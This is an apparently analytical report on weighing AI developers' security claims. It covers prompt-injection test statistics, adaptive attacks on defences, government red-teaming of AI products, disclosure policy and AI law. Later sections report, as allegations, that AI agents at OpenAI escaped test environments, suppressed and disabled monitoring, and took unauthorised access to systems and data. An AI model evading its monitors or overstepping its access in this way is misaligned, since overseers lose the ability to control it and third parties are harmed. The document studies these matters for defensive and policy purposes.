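The number of attempts matters for the same reason. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A developer could truthfully publish any of these three figures for the same model.

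What counts as a failure depends on the scoring rule. FAR.AI's headline claim that two models "did not fail once" refers only to universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on 70 per cent of the requests in an area wouldn't have counted. Anthropic reports most of its adaptive results in two ways, as the share of attempts that succeeded and as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, these figures were 0.54 per cent and 7 per cent (one scenario out of 14).

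### What a rate of zero allows

If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. Statisticians therefore give 1 per cent as the 95 per cent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound.

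An attacker who can try repeatedly is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that 100 such attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts without a success | Highest true rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
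|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.05 per cent, a tester would need about 6,000 attempts without a success.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success regardless of the results of the others. This assumption is often false in security tests.

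One reason is that successes cluster. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54 per cent of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of these roughly 15 successes were in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would probably have been spread across about nine scenarios. The success rate in the vulnerable scenario was about 7.5 per cent, 14 times the published average. A customer whose agent does work similar to that scenario should plan for the higher rate, but would not know to do so from the average alone.

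Clustering also makes it wrong to extrapolate from the success rate for a single attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 4.7 per cent would rise to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The reported rate after 100 attempts was much lower, probably because some targets resisted nearly every attempt while others failed early.

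The opposite error occurs when an attacker learns from each failure. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so projecting from the first attempt makes the system look safer than it is.

In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, Opus 5 withstood ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.23 per cent per attempt. If repeated attempts at the same scenario add little information, there are effectively only 129 observations, and the bound is 2.3 per cent of scenarios. The second figure is safer to use. Both apply only to scenarios like the 129 that Anthropic chose, not to kinds of attack missing from the test.

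Small differences between rates can also be due to chance. With thinking off, Opus 5's rate in the computer-use test rose from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent when Anthropic turned the probes on, which Anthropic notes was one extra success in 2,800 attempts. If Cisco divided its conversations evenly, it ran about 97 per model, so GPT-5.4's 24.7 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.2 per cent, and a repeat test might not find the same gap between the two models.

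### Fixed and adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the choice of attacks can reverse a test's result. The researchers retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers followed each original testing procedure as far as possible, but replaced its attacks with adaptive ones, designed with knowledge of the defence. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. Attacks now succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

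One defence, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Attacks on another defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of its design. Attacks on the classifier PIGuard succeeded 71 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than attacks on the other detectors. The original figures may all have been accurate, but they came from tests in which the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

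The rates above 90 per cent should be read with the same care. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a detector's confidence score. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They warn that the rates aren't comparable between defences and accept that detectors can still block unsophisticated attackers. Their results show that a determined enough attacker can defeat these defences, but not how often ordinary criminals will.

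The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios, while at least one of the many human competitors succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an AI model that scores the results can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. Anyone repeating such a test with automated scoring should have people check at least a sample of the scores.

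Human attackers may no longer have the advantage. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a rebuilt version of an earlier prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them. Few outsiders could build an equivalent, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training jobs.

Anthropic cites the 2025 study as a reason for testing adaptively, and the attack success rates it reports for Opus 5 are far below 90 per cent. That could mean better training, a weaker attacker, or both. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so it hadn't adapted to Opus 5 itself. Anthropic used to run a bounty programme in which people attacked its latest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when it published the card. The results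 are encouraging but don't refute Nasr and colleagues.

### Comparing two system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 both report results on attacks from contests run by the security firm Gray Swan, along with results from the companies' own tests. The table covers only these two models. The companies have since released newer ones, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 includes its own prompt-injection tests.

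| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Result on Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| Version and settings | A "safeguards-enabled checkpoint"; reasoning setting not stated in the text | Extended thinking on; adaptive tests also run with it off |
| Surrounding software | Coding, tool use and computer use, in one average | Adaptive tests report coding, computer use and browser separately |
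| Safeguards | On for the Gray Swan test but not named; not stated for OpenAI's own tests | Adaptive tests run with named safeguards both off and on |
| Attacks | 1,810 from contests in early 2026, up to April; number of GPT-Red attacks not stated | Contest attacks from the first quarter of 2026; 40 coding, 14 computer-use and 129 browser scenarios |
| Attacker's knowledge and budget | GPT-Red attacks automatically; budget not stated | Attacker practised on the coding and computer-use scenarios; cost not stated |
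| Attempts per target | 1, 10 and 15 for Gray Swan; not stated for GPT-Red | 1, 10 and 15 for Gray Swan; 200 in coding and computer use; 10 in the browser |
| Scoring | Gray Swan: at least one success; GPT-Red: average per query | Gray Swan: at least one success; adaptive tests: by attempt and by scenario |

The 8.5 and 2.0 per cent figures can't be compared directly. Both companies also tested nominally the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Gray Swan attacks with 15 attempts, and OpenAI reports 27.0 per cent while Anthropic reports 20.0 per cent. OpenAI's set included attacks from April, which may be harder, and the model's settings may also have differed.

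Comparing each model with Sol isn't a sound basis for a buyer to choose between Astra and Opus 5. Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5's is a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. These ratios suggest that Opus 5 is harder to attack only if both companies ran Sol with the same safeguards and settings, and if the April attacks raised every model's rate in the same proportion. The cards don't establish either point. Anthropic warns that its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest, because contestants had developed the attacks against that model among others.

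OpenAI's tests are even harder to compare with anyone else's. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent, so failures fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent of queries. That is a large improvement if the test stayed the same. An average per query can't show whether the failures were spread across many kinds of task or concentrated in one, as Opus 5's were.

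OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so a model may do better against GPT-Red than against an unfamiliar attacker. To address this in its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. OpenAI doesn't mention a similar step in its account of the prompt-injection tests.

Cards are difficult to compare because OpenAI changes its tests and revises cards after publication. It dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored too well for the tests to show differences. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes prompt-injection results that OpenAI added to an existing card, with low rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. OpenAI has changed the Astra card several times since 3 September, once to correct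 health scores from a misconfigured test. Anyone who quotes a figure should note both the model and the date of the card.

A single tester who runs every model the same way gives a better comparison, and Gray Swan now publishes one called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, failing within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, at 94.3 per cent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the same figures, but both outlets took them from TechCrunch, so they count as one source.

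Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It also works for companies it ranks. It supplies Anthropic's attack tool, tested Astra with OpenAI, and developed benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's low ranking is some evidence against favouritism. The tracker is more useful than the system cards for a buyer choosing a model, though the buyer's own software and safeguards could still produce a different rate.

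### What privileged access adds

Government testers have had much more access than an ordinary account provides. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the product worked, before it attacked the released version.

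CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the agent's AI model, and this succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

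A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, which also needed faults in the ordinary software around the model. The reported success rate of one half is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or the settings. The product has since been repaired, so no one can repeat the attack on it and expect the same rate. A useful repeat would check that the attack and close variants now fail, but OpenAI doesn't mention CAISI running one.

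The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deeper access when it began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI provided unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of their protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off individual safeguards on request. An outsider with an ordinary account can see only that an attack failed, but a tester who can have safeguards switched off can also find out which one stopped the attack and whether the others would have stopped it on their own.

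AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some were about product configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. As with ChatGPT Agent, the testers needed access to the whole product to find these mistakes.

Privileges like these also affect how to interpret a successful attack. OpenAI had turned off the system that bans accounts. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to evade the full moderation system, and it set off a large number of warnings while developing them. OpenAI reasonably argues that a real attacker would probably have been caught first. But account banning is a different control, and it needs a separate test of how many warnings lead to a ban, how quickly the ban follows, and whether the attacker can carry on from a new account.

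Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access, including to classifiers it hadn't yet released, the classifiers' live scores, models with no protection, and internal documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several attacks that evaded the classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

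These accounts are good evidence that outside experts find faults that developers miss, but weak evidence of how many faults remain. Both come from the developers, and neither gives the number of attempts or the success rates before and after the fixes, so a reader can't calculate the 95 per cent bound from them.

When a repeat would be too expensive, outside experts can review the method instead. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to release. It had trained a version for dangerous tasks to see how much harm someone could do with the weights. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could run that experiment, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The reviewers examined the procedure and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final experiment in response. It also published which recommendations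 it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A review like this can catch a badly designed test, but it can't show whether a second team would get the same result.

### Reasons for withholding, and partial remedies

Developers have two good reasons to withhold the attacks they use in tests. The first is that criminals could use them too: GPT-Red could help criminals as readily as it helps OpenAI. The second is that a published test stops being fair. Developers may train on it, deliberately or because it is in material they collect from the internet, and their models then resist those attacks but not new ones. OpenAI worried about this with a public test of hacking ability on which Astra scored 100 per cent, so it built an internal version from 20 software flaws disclosed more recently.

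Neither reason justifies withholding the other test conditions. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a developer made 200 attempts per scenario with thinking on and probes off, and training a model on those details wouldn't help it pass the test. Anthropic published them for Opus 5 without publishing its attacks. If a developer resists sharing its method, an assessor should therefore ask for the attacks and the other conditions separately.

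There are several ways to check a test without publishing all the attacks.

A third party can hold the test set, as Gray Swan does. The developer then can't tune its model to the exact attacks, and every developer faces the same ones. Outsiders still don't know whether the developer trained on similar attacks, perhaps from the third party's earlier contests. The attacks are also hard to keep secret, because each attack on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. OpenAI offers some assessors "zero-data retention", which means it doesn't store what they send, but the assessors usually can't verify this.

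A developer can publish a sample of the attacks. Readers can then judge how realistic they are, and run them to see whether they get a similar success rate. The developer may choose easy examples, so somebody else should pick the sample at random. Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate. If 4 of 50 published attacks succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 per cent. The sample also loses its value for testing later models, which may have trained on it.

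Keeping a frozen version of the model available lets an outsider attack the same model the developer tested. Without one, a different result could just mean that the model has changed. OpenAI warns that the figures it gives for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. The developer also needs to freeze the classifiers and other software around the model, or at least record their versions, because changes to them could affect the result too. Outsiders still won't know whether customers are using the frozen combination.

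Finally, a developer can commit to a test by publishing a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. Before the test, the developer puts the attacks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts into a file and publishes its hash. Afterwards, it shows the file privately to an assessor, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. The developer should include random text in the file so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents by hashing it.

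A matching hash shows that the developer didn't change the attacks or the scoring rule after seeing the results. The attacks may still have been weak. The developer may also have run the test five times and reported the best run, or published ten hashes and revealed only the file that made it look best. The assessor should count the published hashes, ask to see every file, and ask for the server logs that show how many times the test ran.

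## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

A developer might reasonably show the logs of a security test to one assessor but refuse to put them on its website. People who argue about openness often overlook this option and debate only whether a company should publish its security practices or keep them entirely private.

### The case for secrecy

The usual argument for keeping security practices private has three premises:

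1. Details of a developer's security help attackers.
2. Outsiders gain little from those details.
3. A developer should keep private whatever helps attackers more than it helps everyone else.

If all three premises are true, the details should stay private. Premise 3 is hard to fault. Premises 1 and 2 are each true of only some details, so the argument justifies keeping some secrets but not a general policy of secrecy.

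#### Whether the details help attackers

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, set out the principle now named after him, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design, as long as the key is secret. Many people have to know how a cipher works, and replacing it takes a long time, but an army can change a key quickly.

Some controls on model weights pass this test. A thief who knows that two people must approve access still has to deceive or corrupt the second person, and knowing that a link carries at most one megabyte a second doesn't let the thief exceed that limit.

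Secrecy adds more protection when the developer relies on an alarm instead of a cap. Suppose software alerts the security team whenever a machine sends out more than 5 gigabytes in a day, but doesn't block the transfer. A thief who knows the threshold can send 4.9 gigabytes a day and have a terabyte in about 204 days without setting off the alarm, while one who doesn't know it might send 50 gigabytes on the first night and get caught. The threshold works much like a key, since the developer can change it in minutes if it leaks. The developer can therefore keep the number secret and still disclose that the alarm exists.

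Kerckhoffs was writing about ciphers, which are much harder to break than defences built from AI models. Hiding a defence's design can help a little, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks on one defence usually succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

Secrecy is also least effective against the strongest attackers. Employees, former employees, contractors and suppliers all know parts of a developer's security design, and a state with years to try can recruit one of them. Customers have no such source, so a developer that keeps the general design secret may hide it more reliably from customers than from a foreign intelligence service.

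A better argument for secrecy is that individually harmless facts can help an attacker when combined. An attacker who knows the name of a testing firm, the month of the test and the kind of system it examined could work out whose laptop holds a list of unfixed flaws. Developers should therefore review their disclosures as a set, and may want to name the firm only after fixing the flaws it found.

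#### Whether outsiders gain from them

Brundage and colleagues are right that many details need an expert to interpret, and most members of the public could do nothing with a firewall configuration. But outsiders include other developers, who can act on what they learn. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test led Anthropic to discover its own intrusions and warn the organisations affected. OpenAI did not have to reveal a key or an unpatched flaw for this to happen.

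Companies also have a commercial reason for secrecy. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law on disclosing training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public. The same reasoning might justify keeping an unusual monitoring tool secret if it took years to build, but not the date of a penetration test, which a rival couldn't use.

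### Sorting secrets from cheap facts

Some details should stay private from nearly everyone:

- Keys and passwords. Even an assessor doesn't need them, since it can check how the developer stores and uses a key without learning the key.
- Unpatched flaws. This reason for secrecy expires when the developer fixes the flaw and customers have had time to update.
- Detection thresholds, and the exact rules a monitor follows.
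- The names of the people who can approve access to weights, because an attacker could bribe or threaten them.

Developers can disclose other facts with little downside, and readers can learn a lot from them. These include the systems and class of attacker a claim covers, the date of the last test, and the assessor who ran it.

Naming the attacker has a drawback, because a developer that admits it can't stop a determined state reveals that weakness to the state. But the state's intelligence service would almost certainly have assumed this already. Anthropic has published such an admission, and RAND had already reported in 2024 that nobody could meet its highest security level.

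Developers should treat the full list of addresses that a sandbox may contact separately from the number and kind of these exceptions. The full list could help an attacker pick a route out, while the number and kind reveal much less. For example, "Fourteen permitted destinations, all software libraries, last reviewed in June" shows a reader that the rule is fairly tight without giving an attacker any addresses.

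When a developer and an assessor disagree about whether to disclose a detail, the developer can write down what it would let an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise. "Stay just below the level that triggers an alarm" is a good reason to withhold the detail, but "gain insight into our security posture" is too vague, because it would justify withholding anything.

### Four audiences

The table sets out a reasonable division of information, with a block on outgoing traffic as the example.

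| Audience | What it should receive | For the traffic block | What it can then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Each claim with its scope, attacker, dates and assessor; incidents, once contained; a record of redactions | The systems covered, the number and kind of exceptions, and the date of the last outside test | Whether the claim is precise, and whether it has weakened since the last version |
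| Customers under confidentiality | Protections on their own plan; a summary of the assessor's findings; open problems that affect them, with dates for fixing | Whether the block covers the machines that process their data | Whether to buy, and which controls to add themselves |
| Outside assessors | Configurations, logs, full lists of exceptions and earlier test reports | Every permitted address, and permission to try to send data out | Whether the claim is true of particular systems on particular dates |
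| Regulators | Full assessment reports, unredacted documents and prompt notice of incidents | Any occasion when data got out, and what the developer did about it | Whether the developer broke the law, and whether to order a change |

The public should receive more than a slogan because most customers can't negotiate for more information. A bank can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for the assessor's summary, but a start-up on a monthly subscription has to decide based on what the website says.

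Confidentiality agreements also disadvantage people who aren't party to them. A bank that learns under such an agreement that a control doesn't cover its data can add its own control or switch providers, but it can't warn other customers. If a problem affects everyone on the same plan, the developer should tell all of them.

Assessors need detailed information only about the claim they are checking. For example, someone testing the traffic block doesn't need the developer's collection of prompt injections.

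Regulators have the strongest case for seeing unredacted documents, but a government office that stores them for every developer becomes an attractive target itself. Officials could read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and take away only their notes.

### A record of redactions

Readers can account for a redaction only if they know what kind of information is missing and whether it would change the conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't identify the six controls whose caveats Anthropic removed.

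A record of redactions would fix this with almost no loss of security. For each redaction, it would list the place, the type of information, the reason, the effect on the conclusion, and the date when the developer will reconsider. An entry might read: "Under 'Limit on outgoing data', we removed the names of systems that the limit doesn't yet cover, because they would help an attacker. The claim holds for most copies of the weights. We will review this redaction in January."

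A cut's effect on the conclusion is the most useful entry and the easiest to fudge. The cut may leave the conclusion intact, limit it to fewer systems, or remove the evidence a reader would need to check it. At least one person besides whoever made the cut should read both versions and decide which of these happened.

METR has done something close to this. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI explained that METR had published findings from testing before a model's release, after OpenAI had reviewed them for confidential material. OpenAI quoted METR's note: "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone". A reader still has to trust METR, but METR had seen the full text and had less reason than OpenAI to play down a damaging cut. (Who may approve such a report is a matter for the assessor's contract.)

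California law already requires part of this record. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish if they do so to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. They don't have to state how a redaction affects the conclusion, so a developer that wants readers to believe a heavily redacted document should add that.

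### What companies disclose voluntarily

#### The Future of Life Institute survey

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its July 2026 index graded nine companies using public evidence and a 34-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey.

Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about internal use of models, and nine about other safety practices. None covered how a company protects its model weights. Only OpenAI added a note on security, in a box for extra comments. It pointed to an article on its security measures and described its bug bounty, its policy for people who report flaws, and its grants for security research. These programmes are worthwhile, but describing them doesn't tell readers who can access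 the weights.

Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, the best grade of any company in that category. The grade covers subjects such as published system prompts, voluntary commitments and positions on legislation, so a customer can't learn anything about theft from it.

The survey's design also limits its usefulness on security. The Future of Life Institute told companies to leave out confidential information because it planned to publish every answer, and it let them skip any question. These rules suit a public scorecard, but they mean the survey can collect only information that belongs in the first row of the table above.

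The survey revealed more about testing. One question was whether each company had released the same version of its model that went through its final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had changed the model further and described the changes in its documentation, but its comment said that the model card summary hadn't mentioned the "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes may well have been trivial, but anyone trying to reproduce the results needed to know about them, and a direct question was enough to get the information.

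OpenAI answered that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after many of its teams had begun using the model. It also stated that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind replied that it "aims" to share relevant information with governments in such cases. These answers are more believable because they are unflattering to the companies, and a regulator can now ask for firmer commitments.

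OpenAI also reported that a monitoring system watched "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and read each agent's full record. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Both statements may be accurate, since the survey answer concerned where the monitor ran and was limited to "standard" deployments. But a reader could easily have taken the answer to mean that the monitor would catch a misbehaving agent. Asking whether anyone had tried to switch off the monitor would have been more useful.

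Earlier editions had similar gaps. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, one company said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them, so outsiders cannot assess their independence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it "a win for transparency" that five companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. That is fair, though answering a survey is a low bar for transparency.

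#### The OECD framework and Stanford's index

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes companies' answers to a standard questionnaire drawn up under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Unlike the survey, the questionnaire has a section on information security.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI told the OECD that it works with "expert partners like SpecterOps", a security firm, to simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. The security chapter of OpenAI's 2026 governance framework leaves this out and names no assessor. The 2025 answer gives no dates or results, but the firm's name and the rough scope of its work are enough for an assessor to follow up. The assessor could ask when SpecterOps last tested the systems that store weights and how many of its findings remain open.

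In another answer, about the environments where it tests unreleased models, OpenAI listed restricted access, audit logs and security monitoring. Access restrictions keep unauthorised people out, but OpenAI didn't explain what would stop a model from escaping. Its agents escaped from a test environment 15 months later. The answer may have been true when OpenAI gave it, but it left out the control that later mattered. It is also old, so a buyer should look for a newer report before relying on this answer.

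Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models. The average in the 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Much of the index covers training data, computing power and the effects of models in use, so IBM's high score for openness is weak evidence of good security.

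### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to disclose its practices without requiring it to hire an auditor, and it can require either without giving anyone much power to punish violations. To know what "regulated" means for a particular developer, a reader has to check which duties apply and how far they can be enforced.

#### Disclosure

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls SB 53 the first US law regulating developers of frontier models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer.

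That wording probably explains why OpenAI's framework limits its passage on weights to "unreleased" ones, since OpenAI wrote the document to meet laws of this kind.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer could comply by accurately describing mediocre practices and following them, though anyone who read the description would at least know that the practices were mediocre.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident category for theft of model weights covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury, so developers might never report a theft in which someone copied the weights and quietly kept them. The public might not see the reports that are filed, because the law exempts them from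 California's public records rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Meta, opposed Illinois's frontier AI bill, SB 315.

In the European Union, more of the information goes to the regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Developers that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each signatory sets a security goal that specifies the attackers its measures should stop, including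 insiders. It submits its framework and its reports on individual models to the European Commission's AI Office, and publishes summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Customers may therefore see only a summary of a document that officials can read in full.

#### Audits

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any. The 2025 versions of two other California bills dealt with the assessors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some legal protection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Customers wouldn't have learned much about a particular developer's weights from either bill, but enrolment could have made it easier to find out who an auditor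 was.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would go further by setting national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The June draft would have required developers to publish their security procedures and the Department of Commerce to oversee the organisations that audited them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

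In mid-September the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. Developers have no obligations under the bill until Congress passes it.

The bill could also remove existing duties. According to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Anyone who values SB 53's requirement that developers describe how they secure model weights would need to check whether the final federal text keeps an equivalent. A federal audit would be more useful than a published description, but only if it covered the same weights.

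The White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An audit under the accord could still be thorough, but if a company drops or narrows it, a customer has no legal remedy unless its contract with the company provides one.

#### Enforcement

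California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Violations include failing to publish a framework, failing to follow it, and making materially false or misleading statements about complying with it. The last two matter most to someone checking a security claim, because they mean a company can be punished if its practices don't match its own description of them, though this also gives its lawyers a reason to keep the description vague.

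A published framework also lets outsiders accuse a company of breaking it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty under that law.

New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand documents is probably the most useful for checking security, since it lets officials ask for the system configuration behind a company's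 public statement, though what they learn will mostly stay confidential.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded transparency from the company after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to provide that transparency.

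IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on laws much broader than SB 53. Saxena reported that the June draft of the federal package would have left general consumer protection laws in place. A suit over misleading statements might therefore survive even if Congress overrode the state's AI law.

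The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta's office said the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen a flawed environment for testing models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

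No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It told the Associated Press that since the incident it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) reports that Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these aren't 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the public can't tell how many without the underlying records.

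#### What a lawsuit can bring to light

The state had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, before suing. If the case goes ahead, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for the rules on the test environment's outgoing traffic, the list of exceptions, the alerts that fired in July and the messages of the people who read those alerts. An assessor would want these records too, and OpenAI couldn't refuse to give them to the state just because they were embarrassing.

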